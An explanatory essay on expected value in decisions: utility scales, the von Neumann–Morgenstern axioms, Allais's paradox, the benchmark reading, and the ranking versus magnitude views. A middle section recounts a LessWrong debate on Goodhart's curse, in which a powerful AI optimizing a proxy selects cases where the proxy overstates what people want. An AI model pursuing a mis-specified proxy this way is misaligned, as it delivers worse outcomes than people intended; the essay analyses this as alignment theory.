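# Expected value in AI decisions: a way of ranking actions or a quantity in its own right

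## What an expected value is and what a choice uses of it

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and designers of AI systems use it for choices with uncertain outcomes. An agent (a person, a firm, a program) calculates the expected value of each available action and takes the action with the highest. Taking the action with the highest expected value is a decision criterion, a rule for choosing an action based on estimates.

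Some people who think about advanced AI hold that an expected value matters only for ranking options. Others hold that its size matters too, and that inflated estimates in an AI system are a worry in themselves. Both groups start from the same mathematics, which is older than their disagreement and much less controversial.

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain outcome worth 4 and a gamble on a fair coin, which brings an outcome worth 9 on heads and 0 on tails. The expected value of the certain outcome is 4, and that of the gamble is ½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5. An agent that chooses the option with the higher expected value takes the gamble.

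Nobody who takes the gamble ever gets 4.5. The number is usually interpreted as the average gain over many repetitions. The law of large numbers supports this, because over a long run of independent tosses the average gain per toss is very likely to be close to 4.5. This interpretation fits casino gambling better than most decisions in life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists good reasons not to base the whole rule on it. People choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most. Repeated choices often affect one another, as when a failed course of antibiotics makes the next one more likely to fail. And however long the run, the average is never certain to be close to 4.5.

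### From money to utility

The values in the sum need not be amounts of money. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954; first published in Latin in 1738) describes a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Its expected payout is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would still do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Both men face the same prizes and chances, so the difference must lie in what the prizes are worth to each of them.

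Bernoulli still multiplied by probabilities and added the results, but he used the utility of each gain instead of its price. He assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility grow as the logarithm of wealth. This makes fair games bad for the players. If two people with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even bet, each then holds a prospect worth about 87 ducats, 13 less than before the bet. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the same stake causes a loss of only about 6.

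In current usage, a utility is a number assigned to an outcome so that risky options can be ranked by the expected values of these numbers. Bentham and Mill took utility to measure pleasure. Most decision theorists now take it to measure preference, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to measure how good things objectively are. The formula is the same in each case. Whether the numbers measure anything real beyond an agent's choices is part of the later dispute.

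### What happens when the numbers change

We can find out which features of these numbers a choice depends on by altering them and seeing whether the choice changes.

| Change | Sure thing | Gamble | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4.5 | Gamble |
| Square the two totals | 16 | 20.25 | Gamble |
| Take square roots of the outcomes first | 2 | 1.5 | Sure thing |
| Replace each outcome u by 2u + 3 | 11 | 12 | Gamble |

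Squaring the totals makes them much bigger and pulls them further apart, and none of that affects the choice. Any operation on the totals that never puts a smaller number above a larger one will leave the choice alone. (Squaring is safe in this way only if no total is negative.)

Taking square roots does reverse the choice, although it keeps the outcomes in the same order. The values 9, 4 and 0 become 3, 2 and 0. The gamble's expected value is now ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, which is less than the sure thing's 2.

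Doubling the value of every outcome and adding 3 doesn't change how expected value ranks the options. If every outcome u becomes au + b, each option's expected value becomes a times the old one plus b, because the probabilities add up to 1. As long as a is positive, the options stay in the same order. This kind of change is called a positive affine transformation.

The difference between the harmless change and the harmful one comes down to a single fraction. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p, and otherwise the worst, beats the middle outcome exactly when

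p > (middle − worst) / (best − worst).

The choice between the middle outcome and a fair coin flip over the other two depends on how far up the middle outcome lies between them. With the original values, that fraction is 4/9, or about 0.44. The coin's 1/2 chance of the best outcome is higher, so the flip is the better choice. Taking square roots raises the fraction to 2/3, which makes the middle outcome the better choice. Doubling the original values and adding 3 gives 8/18, which is 4/9 again, so the flip is still better.

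The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6, and a walker can get wet (utility 0), stay dry but carry an umbrella (5), or stay dry with free hands (10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The walker ranks the outcomes the same way in both versions, but the action with the higher expected utility changes.

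So a choice uses only the order of the actions' expected values, but that order depends on the relative sizes of the outcome values. If every action led to one known outcome, an agent would need only a ranking of outcomes. Once there is risk, the agent needs cardinal information about outcomes (how differences in value compare in size) to get ordinal information about actions (which is better, but not by how much).

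### Scales of measurement

The standard vocabulary for this comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). He was responding to a British committee that had spent seven years debating whether sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. The paper sorts scales by how much one can change their numbers and still use them for their purpose. Apart from scales whose numbers serve only as labels, like those on football shirts, there are three kinds.

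| Scale | Permitted changes | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Which is greater | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Order, and how differences compare | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | All of the above, and ratios | Length |

Talc is 1 on the Mohs hardness scale and topaz is 8, which means that topaz scratches talc, not that it is eight times as hard. On a temperature scale, differences can also be compared. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the difference between 20 and 30, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios of lengths are the same in every unit, so one object can be twice as long as another.

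Stevens also noted which statistics suit which scale. The median item in a list stays the median under any change that keeps the order, but an item at the mean stays at the mean only under the changes that an interval scale permits. An expected value is a mean weighted by probabilities, so outcome values need at least an interval scale. They do not need a ratio scale, because moving the zero, as 2u + 3 does, does not change the choice.

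He also offered a quick test: if a scale still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed, it is not even an interval scale. In the example of 4 for sure against 9 or 0, squaring the totals doesn't change which option ranks higher, so the totals are merely ordinal for the purpose of choosing. Taking square roots of the outcome values does change the ranking, so those values must be at least interval. People use the word "value" for both the totals and the outcome values, which causes a good deal of confusion.

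### Where the outcome values come from

All this assumes that the relative sizes of outcome values mean something, which economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted early in the twentieth century. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals an order of preference. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and that 100, 0 and −8 fit them equally well. If utility is only an order, the advice to maximize its expected value is empty, because the recommended action will depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

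Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by looking at choices between gambles as well as choices between sure things. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944.

Suppose the prizes in the running example are $9,000, $4,000 and nothing. We can assign nothing a utility of 0 and $9,000 a utility of 1. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale. To find the utility of $4,000, we offer the agent a choice between $4,000 for sure and some chance of $9,000, and adjust the chance until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 4/9, the gamble has an expected utility of 4/9, so $4,000 has a utility of 4/9 too. For another agent, who is indifferent at a chance of 2/3, the utility of $4,000 is 2/3. The first agent values money in proportion to its amount and takes the coin toss, while the second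 values it by its square root and takes the sure $4,000. Both rank the three prizes in the same order, so their utilities differ only in how they rank gambles.

The method also works for prizes outside the original range. If the agent is indifferent between $9,000 for sure and an even chance of a better prize or nothing, the better prize must have a utility of 2.

There is something circular-looking about this, since it assumes that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility in the first place. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that the method runs the rule backwards, from choices to utilities, and that every measurement of something unobservable leans on an assumption about how it relates to something observable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern went further and worked out exactly when the assumption holds. It holds if the agent's preferences, over prizes and gambles alike, meet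 five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it stays so when both become part of a gamble that has the same chance of ending in some third thing C instead.
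- Reduction: only the final chances of the final prizes count, not how many stages the gamble has.

(Some presentations treat Reduction as a technical assumption and count four axioms.)

By the theorem, an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Any two such functions for the same agent are related by a positive affine transformation.

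An example shows how the proof arrives at an expected value. Suppose the agent with the 4/9 threshold is offered a coin toss that pays $4,000 or $9,000. The agent finds $4,000 exactly as good as a 4/9 chance of $9,000, so the axioms allow one to replace the other inside the gamble. The gamble then becomes a ½ × 4/9 + ½ × 1 = 13/18 chance of $9,000, and otherwise nothing. Every gamble among these prizes can be reduced in this way to some chance of the best one. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers the gamble for which it is larger.

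The theorem leaves the unit and the zero open because the agent's preferences determine the thresholds but not the two end points, which we chose freely. With end points of 0 and 9, the $4,000 prize gets 4 for the first agent and 6 for the second. With end points of 3 and 21, it gets 11 and 15. Both scales represent the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that an option therefore has no absolute utility, and that we cannot use these numbers to compare one person with another. Two people can have the same thresholds throughout even if one person's options run from a living hell to a dream come true and the other's only from bad to quite bad.

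The axioms have critics. Many people object to Continuity because they would never accept a chance of death for $10, although the same people will cross a road, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill. The best-known objection to Independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of 100 tickets is drawn. Many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. When the $2,400 that both options pay on the same 66 tickets is removed, many of those people switch, preferring 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both preferences. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, and others conclude that the axiom is wrong. The theorem also does not cover options whose expected value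 is infinite or undefined.

### What remains open

Suppose an agent does meet the axioms, and the example has a third option with an expected value of 6.5. The totals are now 4, 4.5 and 6.5, so the upper gap is four times the lower. Doubling every outcome and adding 3 changes the totals to 11, 12 and 16 but keeps that ratio. Squaring the original totals instead gives 16, 20.25 and 42.25, which makes the upper gap more than five times the lower, but the agent chooses the third option in all three cases.

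So the figure 6.5 means little by itself, because its unit and zero are conventions. The four-to-one comparison, by contrast, holds in every set of utilities that represents the agent's preferences by expected value, though the agent doesn't use it to pick the best of the three options. On the ranking view, expected value matters only because it ranks the options, so the comparison is a by-product of the arithmetic. On the magnitude view, the size of an expected value has meaning or offers guidance beyond that ranking. The views differ on whether the distances between totals matter once the agent has the order right.

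## The view that expected value only has to rank the options

An unusually clear defence of the ranking view came out of a disagreement about AI safety on the web forum LessWrong. The disagreement began in August 2019, when Gordon Seidoh Worley published *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* there. Alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people actually want. Worley argued that most existing alignment proposals will fail if the system searches hard enough for the best action.

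Worley's argument combines two older ideas, Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Goodhart's law holds that a measure of success stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In colonial Hanoi, one of his examples, a rat extermination programme paid a bounty for tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed. The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if no single estimate is biased, because an overestimated option is more likely to rank first. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes the combined effect, in which a powerful agent that optimizes a proxy (a measurable score that stands in for what people want) tends to select the cases where the proxy is too high. Worley therefore expected that an AI choosing the policy it thinks best for humans would usually choose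 one that does worse than it estimated.

### Uniform optimism changes no choice

A commenter accepted Goodhart's law but couldn't see why the optimizer's curse mattered for safety. The commenter reasoned that an AI that gets less value than it expected from a choice may still have made the best choice available. If the AI predicted an extravagant utopia and delivered an ordinary one, the commenter would not object.

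Replies defending the post, apparently from Worley himself, argued that nobody can observe the real target (having fun, say), only some measure of it (how fun an option looks). The measure has errors, so an agent that chooses by it will keep falling short of the target, and the errors compound because each choice starts from where the last one ended. An agent that cares about several things at once might end up worse off than if it had never started.

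The commenter thought this set the wrong target. If the target is the estimated value of the top option, any agent with imperfect information will miss it. But we can aim for something that an agent could exceed, such as a wonderful future that isn't the best one conceivable. The top-ranked option is then still the most likely to reach the target, even if it falls well short of its own estimate. The defender thought this was only a milder form of optimization, still subject to the curse. He also insisted that we have to care about the estimate, since it is the only reliable way to tell which option is better.

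The commenter agreed that the estimate was useful but drew the opposite conclusion, writing "I see E as a means to an end", where E is the estimate. On this view, the estimate only has to rank the choices. An AI that overestimates all its options uniformly, even by a lot, will make the same choices as a realistic one.

Suppose an AI multiplies every estimate by ten and adds 100, so that options worth 4, 4.5 and 6.5 are estimated at 140, 145 and 165. It still picks the third option, because their order is unchanged. On average it will get 6.5, far below its estimate of 165, but this error doesn't change anything the AI does.

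That result depends on the overestimate being uniform, though. If the AI overestimates only the second option, by 3 points, its estimates become 4, 7.5 and 6.5, so it picks the second option and loses 2 points of real value. The commenter's argument excuses inflation only when it leaves the order unchanged. When the order does change, the mistake under this argument is the wrong order, not the high estimate.

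Another comment under the post argues that when some options really are better than others, the curse will leave the optimizer disappointed, but they will still do better on average than people who tried less hard. In the numerical illustration that Worley's post links to, all the options are equally good, so the optimizer does exactly as well as everyone else. The commenter thought the assumptions this argument needs about the errors were fairly weak, but did not work them out.

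### The comparison-only agent

The first commenter also imagined an AI that makes no estimates of value at all. Given a standard of merit and two actions, it predicts which action is better by that standard, but it can't tell how good either one is. It gives the same answer whether the choice is between a wonderful action and an even better one or between an awful action and a mediocre one. The AI sometimes makes mistakes, but it is still superintelligent.

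An agent that only compares its options forms no beliefs about how well its choices will turn out, so it can't be systematically disappointed by them. Its second choice would sometimes have been better than its first, but this happens less often than it would by chance, so the agent should always take the action it ranks highest.

The commenter then imagined choosing whether to buy the agent or an ordinary AI that does estimate values, and had no strong preference. Both would invest the buyer's money in the same stocks and give the same advice, and both would be equally worrying if someone gave them the wrong standard of merit. Only the ordinary AI suffers from the optimizer's curse, so the curse can't be what makes an AI dangerous.

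I think this is the best argument for the ranking view in the exchange. The defender partly conceded it, agreeing that an agent without a measure technically can't have Goodhart's curse. He strongly suspected that something like the curse still occurs when there is only an ordering, but he knew of no formal proof, and the thread ends there.

Suppose an agent ranks ten actions. The action it puts first may be the best or may belong lower down, but it can't belong any higher. If the agent picks the best action in seven cases out of ten and the second best in the other three, the true rank of its top choice averages 1.3. The top-ranked action is therefore worse on average than its rank implies, even if the agent only ranks the actions and never measures their value. Actions that the agent overrates will also win more comparisons than they should, so they will be overrepresented at the top of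 the list.

The commenter could accept all of this, because the top option in a flawed ranking can still be the best bet. Worley's original worry, that the problem gets dangerous as the agent searches harder, remains unproven.

Another problem is that the thought experiment takes little away from the agent. Suppose the comparison-only agent can compare lotteries over actions as well as actions, and that its answers satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The three actions are again worth 4, 4.5 and 6.5, though the agent doesn't know these numbers. We offer it a choice between the middle action and a lottery over the other two, and it switches to the lottery when the chance of the best action reaches 20%. From these comparisons alone, we can work out that the gap between the best and middle actions is four times the gap between the middle and worst.

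No series of such questions can show whether the three actions are all wonderful or all awful. The commenter described this ignorance, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the same thing open for every agent. So the thought experiment shows that an agent can do without an absolute level of value, but not that it can do without the relative sizes of differences in value. Even if the agent never considers a lottery over actions, the actions have uncertain outcomes, and to compare them consistently it must act as if it knew how the differences between outcomes compare.

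### Ordinal in the economist's sense

The idea that utilities only record a ranking is much older than LessWrong. After von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theorem, economists disagreed about whether it had brought back cardinal utility. William Baumol argued in articles from 1951 and 1958 that it had not. David Henderson quotes the later article in a 2015 post on the economics website Econlib. In it, Baumol says he will show that "in the neoclassicist's sense" the utility index is "just an ordinal measure".

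Cardinal utility in "the neoclassicist's sense" was what the older economists had in mind, an amount of satisfaction that a person gets from a prize whether or not any gambling is involved. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's index comes from choices between gambles. Of the two people who would give up a sure $4,000 for a chance of $9,000, one would do it at a chance of 4/9 and the other only at 2/3. The cautious one may get less extra satisfaction from the last $5,000, or both may enjoy money equally and the cautious one may dislike uncertainty. The index is the same either way, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

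Some readers on Econlib were not persuaded. The economist David Friedman, whose remark had prompted the post, replied that the index makes it meaningful to call one difference in utility twice as large as another. Its unit and zero are arbitrary, but so are a thermometer's, and that does not make temperature merely ordinal. A reader who signed as Charlie found Baumol's 1958 article very strange. He said Baumol admits that only positive affine transformations preserve the index, which is what people normally mean by "cardinal", and then redefines the word to mean a measurable intensity.

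As far as I can tell, this is mostly a dispute about a word. On Stevens's classification the index is an interval scale, like Celsius, so Friedman is right that it gives more information than an order. Baumol can still be right that it isn't a scale of satisfaction. Another reader pointed out on the same page that the argument had failed to distinguish totals from outcome values. The reader called the expected utility of a whole gamble "trivially ordinal" but said the utilities of the prizes have to be cardinal. The ranking view needs only the claim about whole gambles.

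Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) that a theorist gives an option a higher utility because the person prefers it, and not the other way around. Suppose someone takes a coin toss for $9,000 over a sure $4,000. Saying that the toss has a utility of 0.5 and the sure sum 0.44 explains very little about this choice, since the 0.44 came from the person's willingness to take such gambles.

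If utilities only record preferences, a large utility can't be a further reason for anything, which supports the ranking view considerably. But the warning applies only to utilities inferred from preferences. Bernoulli started with a man's wealth, derived the utility of a gain from it, and used that utility to decide what the man ought to do. The ordinary AI in the commenter's shop also calculates before it chooses, and it takes an action because that action's number is higher. For agents like that, defenders of the ranking view have to rely on the simpler point that the agent uses the numbers only to find the highest.

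### Expected utility as the chance of matching a benchmark

If the utilities of prizes must be cardinal, we might still want to know what they measure. In *Expected Utility Without Utility*, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996) gave an answer that doesn't rely on degrees of goodness. They showed that an agent who maximizes expected utility can be understood as ranking gambles by their chance of doing at least as well as an independent gamble, called a benchmark.

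The derivation is short:

1. Start with a continuous utility function that rises with the prize and has an upper and a lower limit. Rescale it so that the worst prize gets 0 and the best gets 1. This is a positive affine transformation, so it changes no choices.
2. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 like this can also describe a random amount. For each x, it gives the probability that the amount is x or less. So there is a random amount V, the benchmark, whose probability of being at most x equals the utility of x.
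3. Let V be independent of the gambles on offer. The utility of a prize x is now the chance that x is at least as good as the benchmark.
4. Average this chance over all the prizes that a gamble might pay.

For a gamble X with a finite number of prizes, the result is

expected utility of X = Σ Pr(X = x) × Pr(V ≤ x) = Pr(X ≥ V).

Suppose the prizes range from nothing to $9,000, and an agent values money in proportion to its amount. The utility of x dollars is then x/9,000, so every benchmark between nothing and $9,000 is equally likely. A sure $4,000 has a 4/9 chance of meeting or exceeding the benchmark. A coin toss that pays $9,000 on heads and nothing on tails has a 1/2 chance, so the agent takes the toss.

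A more cautious agent values money by its square root. Its benchmark comes from a different distribution, in which low amounts are more likely.

| Chance that | Proportional agent | Square-root agent |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is $1,000 or less | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| A sure $4,000 is good enough | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| A toss for $9,000 or nothing is good enough | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A toss for $9,000 or $4,000 is good enough | 0.72 | 0.83 |

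The cautious agent prefers the sure $4,000 to the toss for $9,000 or nothing, because $4,000 is usually enough to match a low benchmark. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use this to explain risk aversion. They say a risk-averse person has a pessimistic benchmark, in which the worst outcomes are the most likely.

Each comparison between a prize and the benchmark is purely ordinal, meaning that we only need to know which is better. We can relabel the prizes in any way that keeps their order, provided we relabel the benchmark the same way. Taking square roots of outcome values can reverse a choice when an agent adds up values, but it can't here, because √x is at least √V exactly when x is at least V. We need numbers only to measure how often the prize wins, which is why the paper calls the result "a cardinal measure of an ordinal assessment".

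It is less clear what the benchmark is supposed to be in real life. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three possibilities:

- It is what the agent thinks would happen if they walked away from the gambles and did something else, as a gambler might leave the casino and play the stock market.
- It is a minimum that the agent wants to reach without knowing exactly where it lies.
- It is the sort of prize that someone in the agent's position could fairly expect.

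They admit that none of the three seems completely convincing, but they find all three more illuminating than the usual talk of cardinal utility.

The benchmark must also be independent of the gamble. If it always equalled the gamble's payoff, every gamble would match it with certainty, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. In less extreme cases, letting the benchmark depend on the gamble gives preferences that violate the Independence axiom. Castagnoli and Li Calzi count this as a strength, because people who lower their benchmark when a gamble looks more attractive may make choices like those in Allais's example, which no ordinary utility function fits. The benchmark reading also requires a bounded utility function. Bernoulli's logarithm is unbounded, so the reading works for it only over a limited range of wealth.

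### Where the utility went

The title *Expected Utility Without Utility* is a slight overstatement, because the utility function is still there, reinterpreted as a description of how likely each benchmark is. A person's curved utility function becomes a lopsided distribution of benchmarks, described by exactly the same curve. To find that curve, we would still have to ask people the same questions about gambles, and they would give the same answers, 4/9 from one person and 2/3 from another.

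The differences between utilities also remain. The difference in utility between $4,000 and $9,000 is the chance that the benchmark falls between them, which is 5/9 for the proportional agent and 1/3 for the square-root agent. Castagnoli and Li Calzi likewise interpret differences in utility as measures of the strength of beliefs. An agent that ranks risky options by expected utility therefore still needs just as much cardinal information, but it can hold that information as probabilities, without needing amounts of goodness.

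This helps the ranking view because someone who finds it obscure to call one outcome "twice as much better" than another can drop the phrase and keep the whole theory. A supporter of the magnitude view could object that the total is now a probability, and that a 72% chance of doing well enough is a meaningful size. That would be a good reply if people really had such benchmarks in mind. But the mathematics guarantees only that a suitable distribution exists, and people whose preferences fit it may never have thought of a benchmark.

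The percentages also depend on which prizes we include. Suppose we add a prize of $18,000 and the first agent still values money in proportion to its amount. The benchmark's top prize is now $18,000, so the chance for each option halves. It drops from 0.44 to 0.22 for the sure $4,000, from 0.50 to 0.25 for the toss for $9,000 or nothing, and from 0.72 to 0.36 for the toss for $9,000 or $4,000. The agent feels the same as before about all three options. Their order is unchanged, and the gap between the top two is still four times the gap between the bottom two.

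## The view that the size of an expected value matters

If an agent's utilities only describe its preferences, it hardly matters that adding an $18,000 prize halves all the numbers. But supporters of the magnitude view usually think utilities measure something that exists before the agent ranks any gambles, such as how strongly it wants each outcome or how many people each outcome would help.

### Utilities as reasons for preferences

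On the representational reading of utility, utilities are a compact way of writing down an agent's preferences. On the realist reading, they measure the strength of the agent's desires, which help to cause its preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, describes the same split over degrees of belief. Constructivists explain the numbers in terms of preferences, while realists think the numbers stand for mental states that explain the preferences.

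Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's can't establish what an agent's utilities really are. Representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now badly wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still acts to keep her safe. A theorem that derives his utilities from his preferences will assign him the same ones as before the blow, though they no longer describe what he wants.

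Meacham and Weisberg also object that the theory offers little advice under the representational reading. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that these people get more utity from a bargain on groceries. But if utility includes every habit and impulse, they say, it is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". Telling people to maximize it then gives them no reason to change what they do.

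Buchak (2009), reviewing *Decision Theory and Rationality* by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, reports a similar argument from the book. If utility only measures the preferences people reveal by choosing, we can use decision theory to require consistency of them, but not to explain their choices or judge how they should choose in a new situation. Bermúdez considers letting utility measure how good outcomes really are, which would allow us to judge new choices. But he thinks agents couldn't use such a theory, because they know what is good only through their own beliefs.

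Easwaran, in *Decision Theory Without Representation Theorems*, builds the theory in the realist's direction, taking probabilities and utilities as given and deriving preferences from them. He starts from dominance, the principle that an action is preferable if it turns out better whatever happens, and adds conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between two actions. The resulting theory can yield all the same decisions as ordinary expected utility theory.

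A supporter of the ranking view can accept nearly all of this. Even if desires come first and cause preferences, an agent that has to pick one option still needs only the order of its preferences. Meacham and Weisberg do not deny this, but they argue that sizes matter for degrees of belief. You could decide almost without thinking whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. You would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because those two beliefs are much closer in strength. When two beliefs are close enough, you may choose out of habit.

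The same could be true of desires, although Meacham and Weisberg don't extend the point to them. A person with options worth 4 and 4.5 might hesitate or choose out of habit, while one with options worth 4 and 6.5 would not. A bare ranking can't explain that difference. But this argument is about psychology, and it doesn't apply to an agent that always takes the option with the higher value, however small the gap.

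Realism is also not enough to support the magnitude view, because strength of desire could be as real as temperature and still have an arbitrary unit and zero.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes a position between the two readings. It treats utility as the strength of everything that motivates an agent, including a sense of duty as well as cravings, but it uses choice as the natural standard for comparing those strengths. If I get out of bed from duty, my sense of duty is stronger than my desire to stay there. But choices are imperfect evidence. Someone who takes an apple over a banana may do so because they wrongly believe the banana is made of wax. And if someone offered you a gamble between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano, the offer would change what you believe about the world.

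The draft on realism also compares expected value with length. Suppose we replace each length of x metres with the number 10^x. Rods of 2 and 3 metres become 100 and 1,000, and we find their combined length by multiplying, which gives 100,000 instead of 5. Length is still a quantity on this scale, because both scales describe what happens when we lay rods end to end. So being able to square expected values without changing a choice doesn't prove that they are only an order. But a supporter of the magnitude view needs to find an equivalent of laying rods end to end, a use for expected values in which their sizes matter.

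### Lives that can be counted

The most obvious cases for this view involve quantities that exist before anyone has preferences over gambles, such as lives saved. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. He pictures each action as a city on a square plot of land. Each possible outcome is a skyscraper that covers a share of the land equal to the outcome's probability and is as tall as its utility. The expected utility is the total volume of the buildings. The certain rescue is a low building that covers the whole plot. The gamble is a tower on 1% of the land that is 1,000 times as tall, so it has ten times the volume.

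If every life counts equally, these volumes are numbers of lives, in this case ten and one. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, this scale has a natural zero (nobody saved) and a natural unit (one life), so it makes sense to say that one expected value is ten times another.

Tomasik (2007), in *Why Maximize Expected Value?*, gives such numbers a meaning for each person involved. Suppose N people need help, and T of them, picked at random, will get it. T is uncertain. Then

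Pr(a given person gets help) = Σ Pr(T = t) × t/N = E(T)/N,

where E(T) is the expected number of people helped. In his example, a disease is about to kill all 20,000 people on an island, and a medical team has $10,000 for painkillers. One drug always works and costs $2.04 a dose, so it can help about 4,900 people. The other costs $1 and works half the time, so it will help 5,000 on average. Each islander has a 24.5% chance of relief with the first drug and 25% with the second. If they all want the best chance of relief, they will all vote for the second.

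We can do the same with Carlsmith's rescue. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and the safe option saves one of them at random. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of surviving under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them would want the rescuer to gamble.

Defenders of the ranking view reply that counting lives doesn't tell us how much they are worth together. Tomasik assumes that helping n people is n times as good as helping one. If value grew as the square root of the number saved, Carlsmith's tower would be only about 32 times as tall as the low building. Its volume would be 0.32, compared with 1 for the low building, so the certain rescue would have the higher expected value. The vote avoids part of this problem, because each voter compares only their own chances. But it works only while nobody knows whom the safe option would save, because that person would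 vote against the gamble.

Another argument in *On expected utility, part 2* reaches the same conclusion with almost no use of sizes. An urn holds 100 numbered balls, and the gamble saves all 1,000 people if ball 1 is drawn. Saving one of them, Bob, on ball 2 instead would be just as good, since both balls are equally likely. We can keep moving people this way until ten are saved whichever ball is drawn. The gamble is now a certainty of saving ten people, which is better than a certainty of saving one.

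Each step is a judgement that one thing is better than another or that the two are equally good. The comparison-only agent could make all of these judgements, and the figure of ten lives appears only at the end. This rather favours the ranking view. Someone could still reject the first step, because the moves raise the chance that anybody is saved from 1% to 100%, and a person who cares about that chance will think the moves improve the gamble.

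Lives are also an unusually convenient case, which the same essay calls "easy mode". It contrasts them with a choice between taking a walk and staying at home to protect a garden from deer. If the garden is worth ten walks, then having both is worth 11, the garden alone 10 and the walk alone 1, so going for the walk has the higher expected value if the chance of deer is below 10%. But no fact about the world makes the garden worth ten walks. Staying at home would fit a 1% chance of deer and a garden worth 150 walks, or a 10% chance and a garden worth 15. Expected utility theory requires only that you be consistent about this in your other choices. The argument from quantities that exist in advance therefore supports the magnitude view well in cases like painkillers and drowning people, but poorly in cases like the garden.

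### A hundred plays

Expected values also add up over repeated choices. Over 100 plays, the fair coin that pays 9 or 0 has an expected total of 450, against 400 for the certain outcome worth 4. The coin comes out ahead if it wins at least 45 times (45 × 9 = 405), which has a probability of about 0.86.

| Plays | Expected lead of the gamble | Chance that the gamble is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
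| 10 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 500 | More than 0.999 |

The size of the gap matters here as well as its direction. If the certain outcome were worth 4.4, the gamble would still rank first, but its chance of being ahead after 100 plays would fall to 0.62.

These figures assume independent plays. If a single toss decided all 100 plays, the total would be either 900 or 0, and the chance of being ahead would be one half regardless of the number of plays. Carlsmith gives an example in which the 1% chance of saving 1,000 people depends on whether certain digits of pi are all odd. If they aren't all odd, a rescuer who never finds out could take the gamble every day without ever saving anyone.

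They also assume that the values of separate plays add up. Suppose instead that we add the square root of each outcome. The certain outcomes then total 200, and the gamble has an expected total of 150. The gamble's chance of being ahead after 100 plays is below one in a thousand. The law of large numbers applies equally well to both sets of values, so it gives us no reason to choose one over the other. The law also requires a finite expectation, and Tomasik notes that the long-run argument fails without one.

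Carlsmith thinks it can be worth spending a career on preventing an unlikely catastrophe, even though a person can't repeat that choice enough times for the results to average out. Counting other people's careers as repetitions doesn't always help, because the value of everyone's work may depend on the same event. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and everyone who maximizes expected utility works on stopping it, there is still a 95% chance that all their work is irrelevant.

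Tomasik gives a starker version, in which you can press one of two buttons, once. The red button has a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people from torture, and the blue one is certain to save one person. The expected numbers of people saved are two and one. Tomasik would press the red button and is willing to take the rule as an axiom here. He also considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so an average over those results describes what actually happens. But this interpretation can't help with uncertainty about a mathematical fact, which is the same in every branch. In the end he finds it intuitive that importance should grow in proportion to probability, so that "the expected value just is how much I think the possible outcome matters".

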